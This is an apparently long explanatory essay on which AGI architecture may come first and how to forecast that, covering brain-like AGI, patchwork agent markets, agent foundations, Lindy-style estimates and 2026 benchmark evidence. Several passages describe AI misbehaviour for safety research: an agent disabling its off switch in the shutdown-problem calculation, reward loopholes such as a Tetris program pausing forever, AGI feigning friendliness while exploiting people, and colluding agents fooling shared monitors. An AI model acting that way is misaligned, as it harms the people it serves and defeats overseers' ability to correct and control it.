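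The cortex is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that people will find it soon, because even a short algorithm can be hard to find. Neuroscientists also disagree about how much the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which describes changes to his series of introductory essays, Byrnes lists Randall O'Reilly, who headed the laboratory where Herd worked, among the scientists who probably agree with him. He lists Steven Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists among those who probably don't. If the evolutionary psychologists are right that evolution built a lot of specialised structure into the cortex, there is more to discover. Others suspect that LLMs already do roughly what the cortex does, and that the missing ingredients are in other parts of the brain. That would favour Herd's forecast over Byrnes's.

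#### How little computing power it might need

Byrnes guesses that an AGI with human-level ability and speed could run on roughly one consumer gaming GPU. He thinks one might even be enough to train it from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation used to train LLMs in 2022. He bases this on the brain, which, according to his *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (first published in 2023), performs fewer calculations per second than a single good GPU and almost certainly has less memory than 1,000 of them.

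Memory is the more doubtful part of this estimate. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte gaming card. A good algorithm might store the same knowledge much more compactly, but nobody can test this without the algorithm.

Even 3,000 gaming cards would be a small installation for today's AI companies. If Byrnes is roughly right, tens of thousands of groups could eventually train such a system, and governments could not control it by tracking the largest data centres. He also expects little warning, with at most about two years between the first brain-like system that looks relevant to AGI and one far better than people at almost everything.

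#### Why he withdrew the word "plateau"

Byrnes used to say that LLMs would plateau before they could transform the world. In June 2026 he added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* saying that he stood by the essay but regretted the word "plateau". He points out that chess programs are still improving, with each new version of Stockfish easily beating the one before, yet no chess program will take over the world. LLMs might likewise keep improving at some things while always being bad at others that a transformative AI would need.

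This version of the claim is clearer but harder to test, because a rising benchmark score counts against it only if the benchmark measures one of the missing abilities. Byrnes described the main missing ability in early 2026 to Liron, the host of the podcast Doom Debates. He doubts that millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data, would go on inventing concepts and building on them, as people did when they developed science and a global economy. An LLM holds most of its knowledge in its weights, while any new idea it has during use exists only in the limited text it can consider at once.

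Liron suggested that developers might fix this by having the system take notes and retraining it every few days, which is close to what Herd expects. Byrnes replied that human-style progress requires constantly updating the weights with new knowledge that is actually good, and he doesn't think LLMs can do that. He also conceded that LLMs were probably already more capable than he would have predicted if pressed. He had never held a strong view on how far they would get, so this is evidence against his intuitions about LLMs more than against his theory.

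#### Three objections

The first objection is that if a much better paradigm existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes accepts that such discoveries are rare in fields where success would be very profitable, but points out that wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin could both have appeared years earlier than they did. The Riemann hypothesis is still unproven despite a long-standing $1 million prize, and its proof might turn out to be elegant. These examples show only that people can miss a simple idea for a long time, so Byrnes relies on the cortex to argue that there is one to find.

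A better version of this objection is that an unfinished brain-like system should already be useful for something, so there ought to be signs of progress. Byrnes replies by comparing brain-like AGI with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a lot of training to reach the level of a skilled human and comparatively little more to become far better. LLMs look impressive early because they copy what people have written, whereas a system that starts from nothing may look unimpressive until it is nearly finished. Byrnes allows that an early version might be profitable in robotics, for example, without seeming like a path to AGI.

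The second objection is that LLMs will become superhuman before any rival architecture is ready. Byrnes disagrees, though he says he could be wrong and is glad others are preparing for that possibility. He doesn't explain all his reasons publicly because he fears helping people build AGI sooner, so readers can't fully assess them.

LLMs might also invent the new paradigm themselves. Byrnes expects them to remain research tools, more like a programming library than an independent scientist. He adds that he may not care who makes the discovery, because someone has to prepare for what follows. But LLMs that could invent a new kind of AI might also be able to do much of the safety research on it, which would make early work by humans matter less. His case for preparing either way therefore depends partly on LLMs remaining tools.

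#### Why he expects alignment to be harder

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that LLMs have been fairly well behaved because they get most of their abilities by imitating people. He illustrates this with made-up probabilities that a model will write a correct proof of some difficult theorem:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 1 in 10^50 |
| After training on text | 0.1% |
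| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 30% |

The chance rises by about 49.5 factors of ten from the first row to the last, and training on text accounts for 47 of them. On this picture, later training mostly selects among behaviours the model has already learned from people. Those behaviours come with human habits and motives, and people who write kindly are usually not planning a betrayal.

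A brain-like AGI would not imitate in this way. If it saw a man queuing for ice cream, it would learn that queuing leads to ice cream. It would not want to queue unless it already wanted ice cream, and it would have no reason to care about the man. Its desires would ultimately come from its reward function, the part of its code that determines which outcomes count as good. Byrnes thinks that, by default, such a system would treat people as things to exploit and pretend to be friendly as long as that was useful.

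Programmers would therefore have to write code that makes the AGI care about people, and nobody knows how. Reward functions tend to have loopholes. For example, a program playing Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Testing would be less informative too, because the AGI would keep learning and might later work out something it had not understood during the test. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* raises the same problem for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Researchers would have to pause the system repeatedly to examine it, which a less careful competitor would not do.

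Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable, because human brains also run on reward and most people care about others to some extent. One of the plans in *My AGI safety research* is to work out how human social instincts arise and then write something inspired by them into an AGI's reward function. He has spent years studying the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, because he thinks many of these instincts originate there.

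Byrnes's neuroscience would probably be of little use if AI kept getting most of its abilities from imitation. But the rest of his work depends less on the brain than the name "brain-like AGI" suggests. According to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, it applies to any AGI that learns a model of the world and uses it to plan how to get reward, whether or not the system is a deep neural network. Byrnes also told Liron that an LLM able to build up new knowledge indefinitely would become more ruthless than today's LLMs. The two agendas therefore share a concern about what continual learning would do to an AI's goals, although Byrnes expects the first AGI not to be an LLM.

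### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues base their forecast mainly on economics. The most powerful models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. This would create a market of many different agents, with software to pass each task to a suitable one. General intelligence could emerge from this market without anyone setting out to build it. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many limited AI services than from one agent.

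AI agents may also cooperate more easily than people. They can exchange information very quickly, and one agent can in principle coordinate all the others directly, without layers of management. Shared technical standards already help agents find and use each other's tools. How soon a patchwork AGI could form depends on how much it costs businesses to deploy agents. If that cost fell to almost nothing, the network could grow faster than its safety measures. A better coordinating program might also turn a collection of ordinary agents into a patchwork AGI suddenly.

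Safeguards that apply to one model at a time can miss dangers that arise when agents interact. In a fraud, for example, one agent might compile a list of elderly customers, another write a convincing letter from a bank, and a third mail it. Each request would look harmless, and each agent might pass every test its developer gave it. Agents could also collude, or fail to coordinate when they need to. If something went wrong, it might be very hard to establish who was responsible.

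Recognising a patchwork AGI would require different measurements as well. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They also suggest mapping which agents communicate and looking for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

They propose four layers of defence: the design of the market in which agents trade, basic safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The first layer includes keeping the market separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, with a person approving any output that would affect the outside world. They expect the layers to work well together if their failures are largely unrelated. Suppose each layer misses 10% of dangerous events. Together, the four would miss only 0.01% if their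 failures were independent, but 10% if they all failed in the same cases. Many agents may be copies of one underlying model, so a trick that fools one could fool them all, including any that do the monitoring.

This plan also conflicts with the forecast behind it. Businesses want agents that can search the internet, spend money and send messages. A sealed market where people approve the results would lose much of the speed and low cost that are supposed to make patchwork AGI likely, so companies would have a strong incentive to trade outside it.

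One piece of evidence for the forecast has dated quickly. As evidence that individual agents still have large gaps, the paper notes that most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. In early 2026 Liron mentioned an estimate of about 14 hours for a recent model, though the test was close to the limit of what it could measure. As single models become more general, a patchwork becomes less necessary for reaching AGI. But better models also make more capable groups, so the dangers of cooperation remain.

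If the first AGI turned out to be a single system, methods for detecting a patchwork would miss its arrival. The rules for markets might still be useful afterwards, since the authors expect several AGIs working together to need similar oversight.

### Agent foundations

Researchers who doubt that anyone can predict the design of AGI can work on agent foundations, which doesn't assume a particular design. MIRI took this approach when there was no obvious route to AGI, partly because its researchers doubted that prosaic alignment was feasible and partly because they suspected that the hardest problems come from the pursuit of goals itself.

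Much of this work begins with an idealised agent that maximises expected utility. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. A standard argument for why capable agents should come to resemble this ideal is that inconsistent preferences can lose an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. It will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps it has the fruit it started with and less money. An agent with consistent preferences can't lose money this way.

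The shutdown problem, which MIRI researchers studied in the 2010s, shows what such mathematics can reveal. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 for finishing its task and 0 if its operators press an off switch, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that they will. Leaving the switch alone gives it an expected utility of 0.7 × 10, or 7. If disabling the switch reduces its utility by 1 but ensures that it finishes, it gets 9. So it disables the switch, even though it doesn't fear being turned off or wish anyone harm.

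An obvious remedy is to give the agent some utility for being shut down. Suppose working gives it a utility of 10. If shutdown gives it 12, the agent does better by getting itself switched off at once, and might behave alarmingly to make that happen. If shutdown gives it exactly 10, the agent has no reason to interfere with the switch, but also no reason to maintain it, and would not give up even a little utility to repair it if it broke. The two utilities would also have to match in every situation the agent might face. The operators want an agent that keeps the switch working and lets them decide whether to use it, which is surprisingly hard to express as a utility function.

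This calculation is the same whether the agent is a transformer, a brain-like AGI or a committee of smaller systems, but it assumes that the agent has stable preferences about outcomes and acts on them consistently. Critics of agent foundations doubt that real systems will be like that.

Today's LLM agents give them some support. Liron, who still expects AI to be very dangerous, told Byrnes that Claude Code had weakened his old belief that an AI given any task, even making a cup of coffee, would try to reshape the world to do it as well as possible. Claude Code was a capable agent, yet it did its work and then waited for the next instruction. Byrnes thinks LLMs behave this way because they mostly imitate people, and that systems that get their abilities from reward and planning would be closer to the idealised agent in the older theory. In July 2026 he published an FAQ whose title calls reinforcement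 learning and search "a terrifying way to build AGI".

The ideal agent studied in agent foundations may not match a powerful AI perfectly. Researchers in the field often discuss instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as money, power and their own survival. According to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, this tendency follows from preferences about the future, especially the distant future, because efforts to gain power take time to produce benefits. People have such preferences, but they also care about other things, such as keeping their word, and a powerful AI could have a similar mixture.

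Some argue that the mixture would not last. A company whose AI cares only about results might outcompete one whose AI has scruples. An AI with mixed preferences might, on reflection, drop the ones that aren't about results, and training that rewards success may favour single-mindedness from the beginning. Byrnes calls these arguments "directionally valid", but he rejects the conclusion that every powerful AI must care about results alone. MIRI's researchers may not believe this either. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* objected that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had never said that all of a superintelligence's preferences would concern future outcomes.

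Agent foundations is therefore less neutral than it appears, because it makes an assumption about how an AGI will behave instead of how it will be built. A change of paradigm would not by itself make the work obsolete, and a move from imitation towards reward and planning would probably make it more relevant. The work would be largely wasted if the first AGI had no stable goals, or goals that changed with every task. The shutdown calculation would still be correct, but an operator could not use it to predict whether that AGI would let someone turn it off.

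## How to estimate which architecture comes first

Researchers who want to prepare for the first AGI need to estimate both whether each design can reach AGI and how long it would take. If one design were certain to succeed in 2070 and another had a 70% chance of succeeding by 2035, the second would probably come first.

### A race between two designs

As an illustration, suppose there are only two candidates, LLMs and a single rival. LLMs have a 60% chance of being good enough to reach AGI, and if they are, they reach it in exactly five years. The rival arrives at a constant rate of 5% a year, so the chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is e^(-0.05t).

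The chance that the rival hasn't arrived after five years is e^(-0.25), or about 78%. LLMs come first only if they are also good enough, so their chance of coming first is 0.6 × e^(-0.25), or about 47%. The rival comes first in the other 53% of cases, because at a constant rate it always arrives eventually. Someone with these beliefs should think that LLMs can probably reach AGI, but that something else is slightly more likely to get there first.

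The answer is different for someone who only cares about AGI that arrives soon. There is a 47% chance that LLMs produce the first AGI by year 5 and a 22% chance that the rival does, so LLMs account for about 68% of the cases in which AGI arrives by then.

| AGI arrives by | LLMs came first | Rival came first | LLMs' share of these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 47% | 22% | 68% |
| Year 10 | 47% | 29% | 62% |
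| Year 20 | 47% | 39% | 55% |
| Year 40 | 47% | 48% | 49% |
| Ever | 47% | 53% | 47% |

Every row uses the same beliefs, but the most likely architecture changes at about year 36. Two researchers who agree about the technology could therefore prepare for different designs if one is mainly worried about the next few years.

The result is also sensitive to timing. If LLMs needed ten years instead of five, or if the rival's rate were 10% a year instead of 5%, the chance that LLMs come first would fall from 47% to 36%. To bring it back to 47%, the chance that LLMs are good enough would have to rise from 60% to 77%. A disagreement about speed can therefore matter as much as one about whether LLMs are good enough, which debates about AGI tend to focus on.

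A more realistic model would spread the probability of LLM-based AGI's arrival over many years. A forecaster would then gradually lose confidence in LLMs as the years passed without AGI, instead of ruling them out at the end of year 5.

### Estimating the wait for a new paradigm from the age of the old one

The rival architecture's rate is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody knows how to build that architecture. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander suggested estimating the wait for a new paradigm from the age of the current one. He used Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that anything which has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more.

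The best-known derivation comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Suppose that someone comes across a thing of age a at a random moment in its lifetime. It will last at least t more years only if its total lifetime is at least a + t, which means that the fraction of its lifetime already over is at most a/(a+t). If the moment is random, that fraction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. So:

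chance of lasting at least t more years = a/(a+t)

The median wait is a, because this chance is one half when t = a. There is a 25% chance that the thing has ended by t = a/3, because this chance is then three quarters.

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an equally revolutionary advance is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. Modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, was 16 years old, so the median wait for an advance on that scale is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

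Alexander is answering people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and so must be far away. By his figures, they should allow a 25% chance that the new paradigm will arrive in three to five years, about when people who think LLMs are sufficient expect AGI. He doesn't mention that the formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance as big as the transformer. The formula therefore supports preparing for an early paradigm shift, but doesn't show that one is likely.

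#### Why the rule might work

The race example assumed a known, constant rate of 5% a year, so a rival that hasn't appeared for 20 years is no less likely to appear next year than it was at the start. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that Lindy's law can arise when the rate is constant but unknown. Suppose every rate up to some maximum seems equally likely at first. Each year without a new paradigm is evidence against the high rates, so the estimated rate falls and the expected wait grows, even though the real chance of a discovery hasn't changed. Over long periods, this gives the same formula as Gott's.

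The physicist Carlton Caves disputes Gott's argument in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). He argues that someone who knows a thing's age is no longer looking at it from a random moment, and that Gott's formula follows only if they know of no natural time scale for it. In his example, a stranger is celebrating her 50th birthday, and the formula gives her a one in three chance of living past 150, which is absurd because everyone knows roughly how long people live.

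Ord responds to such cases by arguing that the Lindy estimate is well calibrated but can be inaccurate. If someone used Lindy's law to guess every person's remaining lifespan in each year of that person's life, half the guesses would be too high and half too low. But the guesses for children would usually be far too low and those for old people far too high.

AI researchers do have some information about time scales. In Alexander's list of landmarks, starting with the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, the gaps were 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. These numbers are hard to interpret because the landmarks differ in importance and people may remember minor advances better if they are recent. Still, they are a reason to treat Lindy's law as a starting point that other evidence can easily outweigh.

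### How far the Lindy estimate can move

#### The starting date

The estimate depends directly on which advance a forecaster counts from. These figures apply the formula to four landmarks on Alexander's list.

| Counting from | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and chatbots (2022) | 4 years | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| Transformer and LLM (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
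| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

The rows cover advances of different sizes, so they don't contradict one another. A forecaster still has to decide how large an advance AGI needs, which is much of what the critics of LLMs disagree about.

A less obvious assumption concerns the starting date. Tom Davidson examined it in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which forecast the arrival of AGI itself. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. He began with Laplace's rule of succession, an older relative of Lindy's law. After n years of failure, the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n+2). When he counted from 1956, the year the field of AI began, the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and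 2036.

Davidson rejected that figure because the rule implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. He preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. After 64 years without AGI, the yearly chance falls only slightly, to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 4%.

The same criticism applies to the transformer. Laplace's rule gives nearly the same results as Alexander's calculation, but it assumes that in 2017 there was an even chance of another equally large advance within a year. If the chance was 10%, Davidson's method gives a median wait of 18 years from 2026 and a 25% chance of such an advance within six years. Both periods are twice as long as Alexander's.

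#### More researchers

Lindy's law is based on elapsed years, but far more people work on AI now than in 2017. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of researchers doubles every three years and each has the same chance of making the discovery. If they did one unit of work in the first three years after the transformer, they did two in the next three and four in the three after that, for a total of seven. They will do eight in the coming three years. Applying the formula to units of work instead of years cuts the median wait from nine years to about 2.7, and the 25% point from three years to about 1.1.

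In this version, the median wait never exceeds three years, however long the field has gone without a new paradigm. This agrees with Ord's more general result that the Lindy effect disappears if the underlying rate grows exponentially.

Davidson's results also depend on what he counts as a chance to develop AGI. In one version, he counts each calendar year. In others, he counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far or in the computation used for the largest AI system, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains in its guide to the method. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation.

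These calculations leave out the possibility that each discovery is harder than the last. Alexander replies that fields usually gain researchers as discoveries get harder, and that the two effects roughly cancel. He expects progress to be faster than Lindy's law predicts, because AI has grown unusually fast and AIs may soon help with the research, so he calls the law a "useful upper bound". That seems too strong, because the wait will be longer if the easy ideas are running out faster than the field is growing. Even his original formula gives a 50% chance of waiting more than nine years.

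#### The lag between invention and use

A new paradigm has to mature before it can produce AGI. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. With the same lag, we would reach a 25% chance of having a usable successor to the transformer in eight years instead of three.

Alexander expects a much shorter lag next time, because companies spent most of those five years scaling up and a new method could use the data centres they have already built. This argument is convincing if the method runs well on existing chips. A design that needed new hardware could take much longer, even if its inventors understood it well.

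#### Whether the next paradigm leads to AGI

Alexander estimates when an advance as revolutionary as the LLM will arrive, but such an advance might not lead to AGI. The transformer was one, and people still disagree about whether it will lead to AGI. The next might make robots much better or training much cheaper without removing the main obstacles. If only one in three such advances led to AGI, Alexander's 25% chance of an advance within three years would mean about an 8% chance of one that leads to AGI.

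Davidson tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. These models made early success less likely but gave similar results for 2036, because they left open how many of the achievements researchers had already completed. A forecaster who thinks LLMs have solved most of the problem and one who thinks they have solved very little could both use these models, but would need to adjust them in opposite directions.

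These assumptions are enough to change which architecture is most likely to come first. For an advance as big as the transformer, Lindy's law gives a 9/14 (64%) chance that none arrives within five years. If every such advance immediately produced AGI, LLMs would have a 39% chance (0.6 × 0.64) of coming first. If only one in three did, their chance would be 53%. No one knows how to measure what fraction of such advances would immediately produce AGI.

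### Methods that use more information

Lindy's law is a fallback for forecasters who know very little. Alexander makes this point in an earlier essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, where he writes that the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it. Four other methods try to use more of what people know about AI.

#### Extrapolating a trend

A forecaster can measure how fast LLMs are improving and estimate when they will reach AGI. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts the usual objection that exponential growth always levels off eventually, but collects cases in which forecasters expected this too early. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for the growth of solar power. In Alexander's account, a team from Wharton made the same mistake in early 2026 with a measure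 of AI capability. For someone with no other information, he again recommends Lindy's law, under which a trend that has lasted seven years has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within the next two.

A more serious problem for choosing an architecture is that one trend can continue through several technologies. The airspeed record rose through propellers, turbojets and ramjets, each of which reached its limits before something better replaced it. Someone could have extrapolated the record correctly for decades without knowing what kind of engine would break it next. Alexander expects something similar with AI. If LLMs stall, he thinks companies will spend a few months trying alternatives they already know about, and progress will then resume from where it stopped. If he is right, someone could use a trend line to predict the date of AGI accurately and still be wrong about its architecture.

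#### Reasoning from missing abilities

Another method is to list what LLMs can't do, such as learning continually, and ask whether anything could give them those abilities. This helps most with judging whether LLMs can reach AGI at all, and less with predicting when, as Seth Herd's early forecasts showed.

Forecasters can also easily misjudge what an ability would add. People use memory together with many other abilities that an LLM may lack, so lasting memory might not make an LLM nearly human, even though a person who couldn't form new memories would lose a great deal. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and assume that LLMs can't do something because they don't do it the way people do.

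Even if LLMs lack something essential, a rival architecture may not have it soon. A brain-like design might be able to learn continually in principle, but it can't become the first AGI until someone builds a working version.

#### Arguing from investment and incentives

Funding affects how fast both competing architectures develop, because it determines how many people work on each and how much computation they have. DeepMind's case against a paradigm shift relies partly on this. The airspeed record supports the general idea, since it stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h when no one had enough reason to pay for a successor to the ramjet.

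But spending reflects effort and gives little indication of the problem's difficulty. It will be a particularly poor guide if the rival architecture is as cheap to build as Steven Byrnes expects, because a small group might build it without appearing in any figures on AI investment. Incentives could also change quickly if LLMs stopped improving.

#### Asking experts

Experts can weigh evidence that no formula includes, but their answers depend heavily on the question. A person who held exactly the beliefs in the race example would give three different figures for LLMs:

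- 60% if asked whether LLMs can reach AGI;
- 47% if asked whether they will reach it first;
- 68% if asked which design is responsible, assuming that AGI arrives within five years.

A survey that asked only the first question could easily give the impression that most experts expected an LLM to win.

The choice of experts also affects the estimate. People who believe in LLMs are more likely to join companies that build them, and neuroscientists who work on learning algorithms may be more inclined to think that AI needs one. Each group knows most about its own approach, but estimating which will come first requires comparing the approaches.

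Each of these methods is better used to estimate one part of the race: the abilities LLMs lack to judge whether they can reach AGI, trends to judge how soon, and investment and Lindy's law to judge the rival's speed. Experts can then check the separate estimates, which are easier to criticise than a single overall figure.

### Why the candidates are not independent

Estimating these numbers separately can still mislead, because the progress of one design affects the others.

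A new design might use LLM components. For example, it could get its knowledge of language from an LLM and use a different algorithm to learn from experience and make plans. Better LLMs would then improve the new design too. The probability assigned to each architecture could also change a lot depending on whether forecasters count such a system as an LLM with additions or as something new.

LLMs might also help researchers find the rival architecture. Suppose that in the race example the rival's rate triples to 15% a year in the last two of the five years, because LLMs have become good at AI research. The chance that LLMs come first then falls from 47% to 0.6 × e^(-0.45), or 38%. So as LLMs get closer to AGI, they could make it more likely that another architecture gets there first. How large this effect can be depends on the definition of AGI, since an LLM that could invent a new paradigm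 without help might already count as AGI.

LLMs' success can also have the opposite effect by drawing researchers and money away from alternatives. If this reduced the rival's rate to 2% a year, LLMs' chance of coming first would rise to 54%. Both effects could occur at once, with fewer people working on alternatives but each getting more help from AI.

A stall in LLM progress could also speed up the rival. Suppose LLMs turn out not to be good enough, everyone realises this in year 5, and the rival's rate then triples as researchers switch to it. The median wait for the rival from that point falls from about 14 years to under five, which leaves safety researchers much less time to change direction. The odds of which architecture comes first don't change, because LLMs have already been ruled out.

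An impressive new LLM is evidence that LLMs can reach AGI, but it may also speed up work on designs that could replace them. It is therefore stronger evidence that AGI will come soon than that the first AGI will be an LLM.

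## The evidence on whether large language models come first

By late November 2026, agents built on LLMs could finish self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person about a week. Yet at OpenAI, agents working alone failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. People who expect the first AGI to be an LLM usually point to how quickly the length of tasks LLMs can manage has grown. Sceptics answer that the tests leave out much of real work, or that LLMs lack something that further growth won't supply.

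### The growing length of tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to do each task, records how long they take, and fits a curve that relates this time to an AI's chance of success. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The model's chance on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and always failed at another third.

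METR (2026) estimated in January that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. By May the best models had reached the limits of the test. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a score of 20 hours might have meant little more than that a model was near the top of the scale.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, LLMs would progress from week-long to year-long tasks in about 20 months, assuming a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour working year.

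Many forecasters extrapolate in this way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's benchmark the best available for this, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. But multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it matters less for recent models, whose horizons are well past half an hour.

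A more important limitation is that a computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. The November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily use reinforcement learning in coding and mathematics, where they can reward correct answers automatically. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is harder, because nobody may know for months whether it was good.

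Mathematics shows how far LLMs can get when checking is easy. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, Byrnes can no longer use the hypothesis as an example of a problem still unsolved despite a large prize. It would also be hard to maintain that LLMs only repeat what people already know, although the proof would be weak evidence about their ability to do work that no computer can check.

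### What happens inside AI companies

AI companies' records of their own agent use cover messier tasks than METR's benchmark does, because employees give agents whatever work needs doing. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
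| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue that the popular forecasts are far too optimistic. He calculated the length of task that agents complete successfully 80% of the time. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

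Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who already knows it might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would still leave the estimates three to four times too long.

The gap looks smaller at a lower standard of reliability. OpenAI's agents succeeded nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours. If the working week reported for Astra is METR's usual measure, the length of task completed 50% of the time, it is 10 to 20 times as long as those tasks, and the same correction would remove most of the difference. Agents in real jobs may therefore be able to do long tasks but fail too often to work unsupervised.

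OpenAI's table also shows that agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. At that modest level of reliability, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months. Comparisons over time are uncertain because employees may give agents different work as the models improve.

Anthropic's records suggest that LLM progress has sped up. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was accelerating the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation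 was not the reason.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, with a lot of uncertainty. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. It saw no major obstacle to another year of progress but had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

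Tom Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), took the findings as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner. Automated researchers could also work on other designs, though, so this doesn't imply that the first AGI will be an LLM. People still seem to supply most of the ideas. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's specialists credited mainly humans with the key ideas behind Astra, although some pretraining researchers had developed ideas together with an agent.

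Naam's figures are evidence about timing more than about architecture. If he is right, LLMs will take longer to reach AGI, which gives another design more time to overtake them. His data don't show that LLMs will stop improving.

### Whether the gains belong to the model or the software around it

ARC-AGI-3 tests a different ability, using simple two-dimensional games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one set of surrounding software and 99.9% with another.

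ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and summarises a long history so that the model can continue without losing track.

OpenAI had already investigated this difference with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that Sol had to work out each game again after every move because the official harness discarded its reasoning. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

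The software therefore makes a large difference even when the model stays the same, and it matters more than the model's reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the Standard harness.

Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims an even larger effect. It says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The company has an interest in promoting its own product, but if the result is right, good software can close almost all of the gap between two models on this test.

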